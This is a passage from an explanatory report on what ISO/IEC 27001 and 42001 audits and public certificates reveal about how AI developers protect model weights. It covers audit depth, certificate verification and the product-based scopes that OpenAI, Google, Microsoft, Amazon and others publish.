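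The auditor would have much weaker grounds to object if Alder added state attackers to the register and accepted the risk. The 2007 edition noted that the client is responsible for the criteria that make a risk significant. HKAS adds a check on the level of risk a client accepts, but only on whether it fits the client's business objectives. Auditors should also evaluate whether the chosen controls can reduce the risks as far as the treatment plan requires, so weak controls could pass if the plan requires little protection against state attackers.

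### What auditors do to technical controls

Auditors can examine a control by observing it directly, looking at the records it produces, interviewing the people who operate it, or testing it. The guidance annex in the 2007 edition ranks direct observation, such as seeing that a door is locked, as the best evidence. A test could involve trying something the control should prevent. At Alder, for example, an auditor could ask an engineer who is not on the access list to try to open the weights.

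What the annex calls "system testing" is usually less adventurous. It means looking directly at a system's settings, or at the results of a testing tool, which the company may have run itself. For each technical control, the annex marks system testing either as "recommended", meaning usually necessary, or as "possible", meaning that auditors can do it but usually don't need to. Here is its guidance on some controls that bear on weight theft:

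| Control in the 2007 annex | System testing | Suggested focus |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to information | Recommended | None given |
| Controlling network routes | Recommended | Firewall rules and access lists |
| Fixing technical vulnerabilities | Recommended | How the company distributes patches |
| Managing special privileges | Possible | Staff who have moved within the company |
| Isolating sensitive systems | Possible | None given |
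| Monitoring system use | Possible | None given |
| Preventing information leakage | Possible | Unknown services |

The annex thus treated directly checking the system as usually unnecessary for the leakage control, the one closest to weight theft. The 2024 edition has a new table for the current 93 controls, so individual ratings may have changed. According to Watkins, the new table shows where auditors might use system testing or visual inspection, and lists possible evidence that the company has designed and implemented each control. The table is still guidance, so auditors do not have to follow it.

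Neither the 2007 edition nor HKAS's checklist for the 2015 edition requires a penetration test. The 2007 edition mentions penetration testing once, in a list of subjects that auditors should know about. IAF's list of the main changes in 2024 does not include a requirement for one. If Alder has commissioned a penetration test, the auditors should be able to read the results, because clients must give them access to reports of independent security reviews. For the control that requires a company to run technical checks on its own systems, the 2007 annex advised auditors to assess the process and the follow-up. An auditor would want to know whether Alder fixed what the testers found, but would not normally repeat the test.

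### How closely do auditors look?

In a commentary on *ISO/IEC 27006-1* (2025), Hinson writes that auditors have "only a passing interest" in a company's risks and controls, enough to confirm that the ISMS is operating. On this account, the scheme relies largely on the assumption that a company with a working ISMS is managing its risks diligently. Hinson's FAQ is a little softer, saying that auditors check controls "to a limited extent", including some testing to confirm that the company does what it claims. But a company could pass with gaps in its controls if its ISMS was good enough to close them in due course. Hinson still describes knowing that a company has a working system for managing its risks as "quite a lot of assurance".

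The accreditation rules require more than a cursory look at controls. Under HKAS's checklist, stage 2 auditors must determine "whether controls are implemented and effective", and every surveillance audit must check this again. The 2007 annex called for auditors to review the implementation of all the controls a company had selected. Watkins, who was not responding to Hinson, points out that the rules refer to controls at every step, from calculating audit time to considering the controls' effectiveness over the whole cycle. Watkins also assesses certification bodies for UKAS and so should know what accreditation bodies look for, though that role also gives Watkins a reason to think well of the scheme.

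The two accounts are closer than they look, because "effective" is judged against the company's own policies and procedures, which under the 2007 annex specify how each control should perform. If Alder's policy is to raise an alert when anyone copies more than 500 gigabytes in a day, and the logs show that the alert works, the auditor can reasonably call this control effective. A thief could still copy a five-terabyte model at 400 gigabytes a day and finish in under two weeks without triggering the alert. A good auditor might ask about this, but to record a nonconformity would need to link it to a requirement that Alder had failed to meet.

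Time is the other constraint. If Alder's auditors spent all 17.5 on-site days on the 93 controls in Annex A, they would have about 90 minutes for each, with none left for the management requirements in clauses 4 to 10. They can concentrate on the controls that matter most and leave some for later years, but they still seem unlikely to examine many in depth. Neither Hinson nor Watkins gives figures for how often auditors test controls directly. Hinson seems to understate what the rules require, but is probably right that an ordinary audit would not reveal how well Alder could resist a skilled attacker.

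### Findings, decision and renewal

When auditors find that a company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, it is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Suppose the auditors sample 40 people with access to the weights and find that three have changed teams and no longer need it. If Alder's regular reviews catch most such cases, the auditors might well grade this as minor. If nobody had reviewed the access list for a year, it would look major.

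Alder would have to correct a major nonconformity, and the certification body would have to verify the correction, before it could issue a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only needs to accept Alder's plan to correct it, so in principle Alder could receive its certificate while the three engineers still had access.

Companies sometimes dispute a finding. Under Schellman's *ISO Business Policy*, qualified staff from outside the audit team consider the appeal. In Hinson's experience, most disputes end in an informal discussion, and auditors hold "almost all the cards" because they can refuse to recommend a certificate. However, the client can always choose another certification body.

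The audit team recommends whether to certify, but people who took no part in the audit make the decision. They should not normally overturn a negative recommendation, and must document their reasons if they do. Separating the two roles guards against an auditor who has grown too friendly with the client. It is less useful against a shallow audit, because those who decide rely mainly on the auditors' report.

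For Alder, each surveillance audit would take about eight days. The auditors check that Alder has dealt with earlier nonconformities, review changes to its controls and SoA, and re-examine some controls. They also check whether the ISMS is achieving the objectives of Alder's security policy. They can agree the dates with Alder in advance, which gives the company time to prepare.

Between these visits, a frontier developer might train a much more capable model or move its weights to a new data centre. The certification body must have arrangements for a special audit if a client makes major modifications to its ISMS. A new model on the same servers may not count as a major modification, however capable it is.

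The renewal audit follows the same procedures as the initial one but takes about two thirds as long. If Alder fails to correct a nonconformity by the agreed date, the certification body must suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope.

### What stays private

The audit report contains much of what an outsider would want to know. It must describe how the auditors examined the risk assessment, which lines of inquiry they followed, and the main strengths and weaknesses they found. It must also list the nonconformities and give the team's recommendation. Details of the audit samples go in the report or in the certification body's other records. Anyone who read these documents could tell whether the auditors had looked at the protection of model weights.

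Certification bodies have a duty to keep this information confidential. The client may show the report to others, and Hinson suggests that companies can also share their security policies or let a business partner audit their controls. Without such an arrangement, outsiders see very little:

| Information | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|
| Audit report, including nonconformities | The company and the certification body |
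| Risk register and treatment plan | The company and its auditors |
| Statement of Applicability | The company and its auditors |
| Records withheld from the auditors | The company |
| Complaints about the company or the certification body | Those involved; Schellman publishes them only if a court requires it |
| Certificate and its current status | The public, for instance through Schellman's client directory |

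The auditors may not see all of the client's records. Before the audit, the certification body must ask the client whether any records are too confidential or sensitive to show the auditors. These can include information about the design and effectiveness of controls. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the ISMS adequately without them. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client arranges suitable access.

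A frontier developer might well use this provision for a diagram of the network that holds its weights, or for the exact rules that trigger an alarm. The auditors could agree to view such documents on the developer's premises without taking copies. The certification body could also conclude that it has enough other evidence and proceed without them. HKAS requires the certificate to include the version of the SoA but doesn't require a statement about withheld records, so a customer could not tell from Alder's certificate whether the auditors had seen the network diagram.

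## What does the public certificate say, and how can an outsider check it?

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires every management-system certificate to include the holder's name and location, the standard and its edition, the scope, the dates, a unique code, and the certification body's name, address and mark. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces these requirements. A certificate does not have to include the auditors' findings, describe any tests or specify which attackers the company could stop.

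### Microsoft's certificate, field by field

In May 2024, Schellman issued certificate 1729711-14A to Microsoft for its Azure cloud platform and related services. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) has 21 pages, mostly lists of products and places. It is a good example of how to read a certificate, but it expired on 17 June 2026, so it is not evidence that Microsoft holds a valid one today.

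| Field | What the certificate shows | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Microsoft Corporation | Which teams run the ISMS |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 27001, 2022 edition | What risks Microsoft identified and accepted |
| Scope statement | The ISMS supporting Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, including their development, operations and infrastructure | Whether model weights are among the information it protects |
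| Services | 14 pages of product names | What information each product holds |
| Locations | The headquarters in Redmond, plus data centres and smaller "edge" sites by city | Which services run where, and which sites the auditors visited |
| SoA version | 2024.01 | Which controls Microsoft applies |
| Dates | First registered 29 November 2011; issued 15 May 2024; expires 17 June 2026 | When the last audit took place and what it found |
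| Number | 1729711-14A, derived from 1729711-14 | How the two certificates differ |
| Certification body | Schellman Compliance, with a named signatory | Who the auditors were and how long they spent |

The list of services has 29 entries under AI and machine learning. One is Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines. The certificate includes it for the public cloud but not for the separate government cloud. Microsoft needs copies of the weights to run this service, and the scope covers the service's infrastructure, so those copies were probably within the ISMS, but this is inferred, as the certificate does not mention weights or name a model. Because the holder is Microsoft, the certificate gives no information about copies that OpenAI keeps itself.

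The locations are less useful than their number suggests, because each is only the name of a city, and a reader can't tell from that whether a particular training cluster was in scope. Bureau Veritas' *Certificate* (2026) for IBM's cloud infrastructure is more precise. It gives street addresses for 46 data-centre sites and lists the scope of each as "Datacenter Operations". It lists design and development under the Dallas headquarters, so a reader can see that the audit covered the other sites only for data-centre operations.

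The issue and expiry dates on Microsoft's certificate are 25 months apart, which suggests that Schellman reissued it partway through a three-year cycle. The 2011 registration date suggests a long record of audits. Under the rules, a certification body may keep the original date after a lapse only if the certificate also shows when the last cycle expired and when the renewal audit took place. Microsoft's certificate shows neither date, so its certification had probably not lapsed.

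Every page of the certificate carries six conditions in small print. The certificate is subject to yearly surveillance audits, and its information is provided "as is", without warranties. According to the third condition, these audits "are not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" that could lead to a breach, and nobody should read the certificate as "a guarantee or assurance that an organization is unsusceptible to information security breaches". Schellman has an interest in limiting its liability and would probably include such a disclaimer however good its audits were. But the disclaimer is also a fair description of an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, so we can't infer from a certificate that a company could resist weight theft.

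A newer example, Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for the telecoms company Lumen, dates from September 2026 and has two more conditions. Schellman monitors the certified system during the certificate's term, and the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the labelling condition on AI management certificates, so a developer cannot properly use such a certificate to present a model as certified.

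### The SoA version, and what a published SoA would add

Certificates under both standards must show the version of the SoA. A customer who has obtained the SoA in confidence can therefore check that it is the version behind the certificate. Other readers see only a version label, such as "2024.01". If the next certificate showed a different version, they could tell that something in the SoA had changed, but they couldn't tell what it was.

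The missing document matters because a certificate does not show that a company uses any particular control. HKAS's *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025), which covers the 2024 rules, notes that a company can design all its own controls or take them from elsewhere, so it could hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate without using any of the 93 in Annex A. A large developer would surely use many of them, but an outsider cannot tell which.

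If Alder published its SoA, a reader could see whether it had excluded the control on data leakage, whether it had implemented that control yet, and whether it had added any controls of its own, but not how strict any of them were. Alder could reasonably keep some entries private, since a list of controls it had not yet implemented could help a thief. The remaining entries would still be much more informative than a number.

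The SoA has an even larger role under ISO/IEC 42001. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the SoA "defines the scope of certification", and the certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system and that the SoA reflects this. This should make it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward process, but the public does not normally see the SoA and so cannot use it to check.

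In the commentary on *ISO/IEC 27006-1*, Hinson objects to putting the SoA version on certificates. Hinson argues that this discourages companies from updating their controls when they discover new risks, because an update would make the certificate out of date. The 2024 rules partly meet this objection. According to HKAS, a company does not need a new certificate if a change to the SoA leaves the coverage of the controls the same. But a developer that added a control against a new kind of attack might still need one.

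### Checking that a certificate is genuine and current

Certificates are easy to copy and stay online after they expire. A copy of Microsoft's certificate is still on the website of Osotspa, a Thai drinks company. Some certificates are also fake. *IAF CertSearch Team Identifies 20,000 Fake or Fraudulent ISO QMS Certs* (Ramaley, 2023) reported the discovery of thousands of fake quality management certificates. This doesn't show how common fake security certificates are, but it is a good reason not to rely on a PDF.

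An outsider can first check the certification body's own website. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* is searchable by company name, certificate number and standard. The reader should compare the holder, number, edition, scope and dates with those on the PDF. IBM's certificate has a QR code for checking it online, but a forger could print one too, so it is safer to find the website independently. If there is no directory, the reader can ask the certification body, which must give the certificate's status, standard and scope, and the holder's name, city and country. In exceptional cases, the holder can ask it to limit this information, for example for security reasons.

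The outsider can next check whether the certification body is accredited. The certificate may carry the mark of an accreditation body such as ANAB or UKAS, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 permits this mark without requiring it. A certificate without a mark may therefore still be accredited, and the outsider needs to look further. A mark is not conclusive either, because accreditation is specific to each standard, and a body accredited for ISO/IEC 27001 may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

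It is best to confirm a certifier's accreditation with the accreditation body, because the certifier's own web pages can be inconsistent. Schellman's business policy lists ANAB accreditations for five standards, not including ISO/IEC 42001, but a banner on its certificate directory announces ANAB accreditation for that standard. The policy page is probably out of date, but a reader who saw only that page would wrongly conclude that Schellman's AI certificates were unaccredited.

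The marks are also changing. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the new international organisation took over on 1 January 2026, but its predecessors' marks remain valid. ANAB expects them to stay in use until at least January 2029, so an International Accreditation Forum (IAF) mark on a recent certificate is not suspicious.

The third check is to search IAF CertSearch, an international database with a free public search. Johnston (2025), in *IAF CertSearch API*, reported that it held more than 3.2 million certifications, including those no longer active, from over 2,400 certification bodies. According to NSF's *What You Need to Know About IAF CertSearch*, a match confirms that the certificate is valid, that the certification body is accredited and that the accreditation body belongs to the international arrangement.

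The absence of a match is much weaker evidence, because a genuine certificate may be missing from IAF CertSearch. IAF (2023) made it compulsory for certification bodies to upload their accredited certificates and update the data at least monthly, and UKAS told the bodies it accredits to comply by 26 October 2024. But Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the rule. It warns in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that uploading certificates may even breach confidentiality requirements, and it rates ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as particularly sensitive. IAF also lets certification bodies hide entries for reasons such as national security or a significant risk to people's safety.

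Industry registries can help a reader find out that a certificate exists, but they are a poor substitute for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry for Anthropic, "created or renewed" on 21 October 2025. Anthropic had announced its certificate nine months earlier, so the registry date is not the date of certification. The entry describes the standard in general terms, so a reader needs the certificate itself to learn which of Anthropic's activities it covers.

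### Suspension, withdrawal and narrower scopes

A certificate can stop being valid before its expiry date. In March 2026, European Accreditation ruled on a case in which certification bodies issued one-year certificates, partly to stop clients from misusing a three-year one after failing to pay for the next audit. It did not allow this, because the expiry date has to match the three-year certification cycle. A company can therefore lose its certification in the first year and still have a PDF that appears valid for two more years.

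Quality Austria Central Asia's *Client Directory Profile* has examples from quality management. It lists a gearbox assembler's certificate as suspended and a component maker's as withdrawn, although both have expiry dates in 2027. What an outsider can see depends on where they look:

| Event | Copy already online | Certification body's directory | CertSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | No change | Schellman marks the certificate as suspended and treats it as invalid | "Suspended", usually within a month |
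| Withdrawal | No change | "Withdrawn" in some directories; in others the entry may simply disappear | "Withdrawn", usually within a month |
| Narrower scope | No change | The new scope, if the directory shows scopes | The new scope, usually within a month |

CertSearch must keep a suspended or withdrawn status on record for at least three years after the decision. The IAF says users can also put a certificate on a watchlist and receive an alert if its status changes. Accreditation bodies must also report when a certification body loses its accreditation, according to IAF CertSearch's *Suspension of accreditation*.

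None of these sources has to give the reason for a change in status. IAF requires accreditation bodies to indicate whether a change in a certification body's status was voluntary, but it has no equivalent rule for certified companies. A developer that stopped paying for audits and one that failed to fix a serious nonconformity could both appear as "withdrawn".

A reduction in scope is the easiest change to miss. Suppose Alder's certificate covers its research cluster and customer service, and Alder later removes the cluster. The certification body issues a revised certificate, which must be distinguishable from the old one, for example by a version number. But the revised certificate does not have to list what Alder removed, CertSearch is not explicitly required to keep the earlier scope, and the status would still be "active". An outsider would need both versions to see that the weights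 of Alder's next model might no longer be covered, so anyone relying on a certificate should save a dated copy.

IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a summary by an American accreditation body, also lists duties that certified companies must agree to in a legally enforceable arrangement. If their certification is withdrawn, they must stop using advertising that refers to it, and if its scope is reduced, they must amend that advertising. These duties do not cover copies that other people have put online.

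### Accredited, unaccredited and "aligned"

Hinson points out that "literally anyone can issue certificates", so a company that falls well short of ISO/IEC 27001 could buy one or simply declare that it conforms. Accreditation is the safeguard against bought certificates, but some common phrases do not refer to an audit of the company at all:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "Certified to ISO/IEC 27001", with accreditation | An audit by a firm that an accreditation body has assessed |
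| "Certified to ISO/IEC 27001", without accreditation | An audit by a firm that may not follow the rules for certification bodies |
| "Self-certified" or "compliant" | Possibly only the company's own assessment |
| "Aligned with ISO/IEC 27001" | Anything from a complete ISMS that nobody has audited to a few borrowed controls |
| "Hosted on certified infrastructure" | An audit of another company |

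"Aligned" has no fixed meaning, and a reader cannot look the claim up in a directory. It can still be an honest description, for instance of a young company that has built an ISMS but not yet applied for certification. Asking for a certificate number is a quick way to find out whether the company has a certificate.

A developer that rents machines from Azure could truthfully describe its infrastructure as certified while Microsoft's certificate is valid. That certificate would be relevant to the data centre's physical security and Microsoft's staff, but it would not cover how the developer decides which of its engineers can download model weights.

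A certified company's agreement with its certification body also forbids it to imply that the body has certified a product or service, or that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. If a developer advertised a model as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", the certification body would have to act, and could demand a correction, suspend the certificate or publicise the breach. A developer that claims only to be "aligned" with the standard has no such agreement, so no certification body has a duty to correct it.

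## Which AI developers hold certificates, and what do the scopes cover?

Most of the large American AI developers hold at least one of the two certificates. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and several of them also hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Their published scopes are mainly lists of products.

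The table shows the position in early December 2026. A dash marks a detail that is best taken from the certificate itself.

| Developer | Standard | Certification body | Published scope | Latest evidence | Can anyone see the certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001 | – | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | July 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | – | Consumer and business "products and models" | Undated | Unclear |
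| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001 | – | – | Undated | On request |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | Schellman | – | October 2025 | Anthropic says it is in its Trust Center |
| Google | ISO/IEC 27001 | EY CertifyPoint | Google Cloud, Workspace, shared infrastructure and other services | July 2026 | On request; an expired copy is online |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | – | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | December 2024 | Google says it is in IAF CertSearch |
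| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 27001 | Schellman | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services | Expired June 2026 | An expired copy is online |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | – | – | Undated | Through Microsoft's Service Trust Portal |
| Amazon | ISO/IEC 42001 | – | Four AWS services | November 2025 | Through the AWS customer console |
| Mistral | ISO/IEC 27001 | AFNOR, according to a third party | – | Undated | On request |
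| xAI | Neither found | | | November 2026 | |

The table does not cover Meta, the main Chinese developers or Amazon's ISO/IEC 27001 certification, and these omissions are not evidence that the certificates don't exist. Meta is not among the six companies CEPA names, but that list may be incomplete.

Outsiders can learn even less about the Statements of Applicability (SoAs). OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists an "ISO SoA", but only customers with accounts can read some of the portal's documents, and this may be one of them. Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral do not mention an SoA in their announcements.

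### xAI and Mistral

xAI, the developer of Grok, has published several statements that a hurried reader could take for certification. Its security page, SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security*, which now uses the company's new name, lists about 30 security measures and no ISO certificate. In xAI's *Security*, a set of answers for customers, the company claims only a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which is an American form of audit report on a company's controls over a period. The company's framework for managing AI risks, published by xAI (2026) in June, "references" ISO/IEC 42001 and says that the company considers such standards in its annual reviews. That does not amount to a claim of certification.

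The Cloud Security Alliance's registry has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry for Anthropic and also has an entry for Grok. But the Grok entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Grok* (2026), is a self-assessment, in which the company answers yes, no or not applicable to questions about its own controls.

xAI may be working towards certification. A job advert carried on a recruitment site, Duke Capital Partners' *Sr. Security Engineer*, seeks someone to run audits against a list of frameworks that includes both ISO standards. xAI could also hold a certificate already, because it shows its up-to-date list of certifications only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

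The French developer Mistral probably holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification*, Mistral AI answers that it "complies with" the standard, which a company can say without any outside audit. Europe Alternatives, a directory of European software, names the French body AFNOR as the certifier in *Mistral AI* and notes that readers have to request access to see the scope and dates. Mistral makes no claim about ISO/IEC 42001 in its answer.

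### Scopes made of products

According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management system "supporting the OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". The API lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models, and the other two are versions of ChatGPT for large organisations and universities. The scope wording does not include the versions of ChatGPT that individuals use.

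OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a newer and longer list dated 28 July, gives the status of eight business products under three audit programmes: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, a related standard for privacy.

| Product | Named in the ISO/IEC 27001 scope wording? | Audit programmes in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API Platform | Yes | All three |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes | All three |
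| ChatGPT for Education | Yes, as ChatGPT Edu | All three |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | No | All three |
| ChatGPT for Teachers | No | All three |
| Codex, an assistant for coding and other work | No | All three |
| ChatGPT Business | No | Two of three |
| OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents | No | Two of three |

The list therefore includes three products under ISO/IEC 27001 that the scope wording omits. OpenAI may regard the versions for healthcare and teachers as variants of Enterprise and Edu. Codex is harder to explain that way, so OpenAI may have widened the scope without updating the older wording. Customers who care about Codex can check the current certificate.

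For weight theft, which systems OpenAI's table lists matters more than which boxes are ticked. Every row is a product OpenAI sells. OpenAI explains that a blank means a product is out of scope or that the framework doesn't apply to it. The systems on which OpenAI trains its models have no row, so the table doesn't show whether they are in scope.

Google's list is much longer but has the same form. On 16 July 2026, Google Cloud listed more than 200 services covered by its ISO certifications or other audits. They include the Gemini app, the platform on which businesses build Gemini agents, and basic services such as Cloud Storage. The list does not mention Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models, or any system for training them.

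Anthropic has published less about its scopes. It lists both ISO certificates in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and refers users of the consumer plans to a separate article. Neither the help article nor Anthropic's announcement of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate quotes a scope. The help article suggests that the certificates are relevant to business customers, but they could cover more or less than the products it lists.

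Scopes of this kind make commercial sense. A law firm that uploads its clients' contracts to a chatbot wants to know whether the contracts are safe, and a certificate for that chatbot is relevant evidence. OpenAI introduces its portal as a way for customers to "feel confident in our ability to protect your data", and Anthropic introduces its list with a commitment to the security of "our users' information". Neither company presents its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as proof that nobody could steal its models. A narrower scope also shortens the audit, but customers' concerns alone would give developers reason to start with their products.

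### Amazon's clean surveillance audit

In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other developers; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit "with no findings", according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.

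This is better evidence than an announcement of certification alone, because it shows that the auditors came back and recorded no problems. But they audited Amazon's AI management system, and none of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions security. If an AWS team had complete impact assessments, clear responsibilities and up-to-date documents, the auditors could record no problems even though too many engineers had access to a model's weights.

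AWS has to run Anthropic's Claude on its own machines to offer it on Bedrock, so if any certificate covers those copies of the weights, it may well be Amazon's. The same issue arises with Microsoft's certificate and OpenAI's models on Azure. A thief would need to find a weakness at only one of the companies holding Claude's weights, so a reader who wanted to know how well the weights were protected would need to check the certificate scopes of several companies.

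### Scopes that include models

OpenAI's AI management system has a broader stated scope than its information security management system. It covers OpenAI's "consumer and business AI products and models", in the company's role as an AI producer and AI provider. This scope includes consumer products, which are missing from the ISO/IEC 27001 wording, and lists models separately from products.

The word "producer" could matter too, because Schellman counts organisations that design or train AI models as producers and gives OpenAI as an example. An AIMS that covers OpenAI as a producer should therefore include at least some model development, which a list of finished products might not.

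OpenAI's published scope for ISO/IEC 42001 mentions models, but this would be more reassuring in its scope for ISO/IEC 27001, which doesn't mention them. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to consider the theft of whatever is in scope. Under ISO/IEC 42001, OpenAI could include every model it has ever trained and still conform without assessing the risk that someone might copy the weights.

It is also unclear whether outsiders can read OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI writes that it "maintains" an AIMS, and a badge on the same page reads "ISO 42001 Certified". CEPA also counts the company as certified. But OpenAI's portal, which has an announcement that the public can view the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, has none for ISO/IEC 42001 and omits ISO/IEC 42001 from its summary of the company's certifications. OpenAI probably has the certificate, but a reader may have to ask for it to find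 out whether "models" includes those still in training.

Google's ISO/IEC 42001 scope focuses more on products. Manfra (2024), Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, announced the certification in December 2024. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as covered, but does not mention the models behind the app. Microsoft's certificate may be more specific, but readers have to look for it in Microsoft's Service Trust Portal.

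IBM presented its ISO/IEC 42001 certification as assurance for organisations that build on its Granite models, and described itself as the first major developer of open-source AI models to earn it. IBM publishes the weights of these models for anyone to download, so there are no secret weights to steal. The certificate may still be valuable to IBM's customers, who want to know that it develops its models responsibly. But because a company can earn ISO/IEC 42001 certification for models whose weights it gives away, the certificate is not in itself evidence that a developer keeps its weights secret.

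### Training systems and unreleased models

Someone trying to judge the risk of weight theft would want the scope to mention four things: the clusters on which the developer trains its models, the places where it stores weights, the networks its researchers use, and the models it has not released. None of the published wording names any of them. Some of it comes close enough to leave room for argument:

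| Scope | Closest wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ISO/IEC 27001 | The system "supporting" the API and two versions of ChatGPT | Whether research systems count as support |
| OpenAI, ISO/IEC 42001 | "Products and models" | Whether this includes unreleased models |
| Google, ISO/IEC 27001 (2024 certificate) | "Selected production infrastructure" | What Google selected, and whether training counts as production |
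| Google, ISO/IEC 42001 | The Gemini app | Whether the AIMS covers how Google trains the models behind the app |
| Microsoft, ISO/IEC 27001 (2024 certificate) | "Development, operations, and infrastructure" of online services | Whether developing a service includes training a model for it |
| Amazon, ISO/IEC 42001 | Amazon Bedrock | Whether the AIMS covers how Amazon trains its own models |

Anthropic and Mistral are missing from this table because neither quotes its scope in its public statements.

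Microsoft's ISO/IEC 27001 scope probably comes closest to covering model training, because it explicitly includes development. But "their development" means the development of Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services. Engineers can develop an online service around a model that another team or company has trained, so the scope does not necessarily cover the training.

A scope that lists products cannot include a model that is still in training, because the model has no product name until the developer launches it. Yet that model may be the company's most valuable asset. A rival who stole it would get the next generation of the technology before anyone could buy it, and perhaps before the developer had finished testing what the model can do.

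Even released models come in many versions. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier developers keep portfolios that include checkpoints, internal research models, preview builds for partners and customised weights transferred to a customer's data centre. They warn against "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume it represents the rest. The tick beside "API Platform" on OpenAI's list applies to a service and doesn't show which of these versions the auditors considered, if any.

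### The boundary mismatch

Brundage and colleagues call a related problem a "boundary mismatch". A developer may protect its public API well, with strong login checks, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, but leave its training systems, weight storage or internal code less protected. An auditor who examined only the API could correctly report that it was secure. But a thief who copied the weights from a training system would not need to attack the API, and the API's safeguards would not apply to the stolen model.

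They argue that even honest auditors can easily make this kind of mistake, because they are tempted to examine the systems that are easiest to understand instead of those that carry the most risk. They recommend auditing the company as a whole. ISO/IEC 27001 lets the company choose what the audit covers, and the published scopes suggest that developers have mostly described their certificates in terms of services.

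Suppose Alder chooses the shorter audit and certifies only the part of the company where 150 people run its service for customers. It has three copies of its best model:

| Copy of the weights | Who can read it | In the certificate's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| On the servers that answer customers | 12 engineers | Yes |
| On the research cluster | 400 researchers | No |
| In a backup that a former employee made | Anyone with a company login | No |

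The auditors check the list of 12 engineers, find it in order and recommend a certificate. Their conclusion is right, and Alder describes its scope accurately. But the three copies are identical, so a thief can choose whichever is easiest to reach, and strong protection for the first copy does almost nothing to reduce the risk that one of the other two is stolen.

A partial scope is more of a problem for weights than for much other information, because weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. By contrast, if Alder certified the system holding its European customers' records but not the one holding its American customers' records, the European customers would still benefit, because a thief who broke into the American system would not get their data.

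This argument shows that a developer could hold a certificate and still have exposed training systems, not that any particular developer does. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen, and think there are probably more cases that aren't public. This is some evidence that thieves target the research side of these companies. But stealing research is different from stealing weights, and Brundage and colleagues don't say whether the systems involved were outside the scope of a certificate.

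A certificate could also understate how well a developer protects its models. A research cluster doesn't have to accept requests from the public, so a developer could cut it off from the internet more thoroughly than it could a public service. Birch, the imaginary developer that planned for a state attacker, keeps its weights on a separate network. If Birch certified only its product, the certificate would leave out some of its best defences.

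### Could a product scope include the weights anyway?

A certificate may cover model weights even if its scope statement does not mention them. The servers behind a product need the weights, as with OpenAI's models on Azure, so a developer could reasonably argue that anyone who certifies the system supporting an API should have to consider those copies. OpenAI says that an independent auditor has evaluated the "infrastructure supporting" its API and business products, which suggests that the audit considered the models.

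The reply may apply to research systems too. Large companies tend to share basic services across departments, so researchers and product engineers may log in through the same identity system, use laptops that the same team manages, and store files with the same cloud provider. If Alder has one system for accounts, and auditors check that it promptly removes the accounts of people who leave, the check is also relevant to the research cluster. Employees may also try out an unreleased model on the same servers that answer customers, in which case that model's weights might be in scope before the company announces it.

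Google provides the best public evidence for this view. Google Cloud confirms that Google certifies what it calls its Common Infrastructure separately from its cloud products. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024) for that infrastructure covers more than 100 data centres and many offices, including ones in Mountain View and London. All 93 controls in Annex A were in scope, including the one on data leakage. This is more than most readers learn about a company's statement of applicability. If Google trained or stored models on that infrastructure, these controls may well have applied to the models' weights.

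The certificate expired in May 2024. Google says that its Common Infrastructure is still certified, but a newer certificate could have a different scope. Even this unusually detailed certificate doesn't show whether the weights were included. It limits the scope to "Enterprise Customers" and to "selected production infrastructure", without identifying what Google selected. A data centre can hold both selected and unselected machines, so finding its city on the list would not show that weights stored there were covered. The certificate refers to an internal Google manual, dated July 2023, for the exact boundary.

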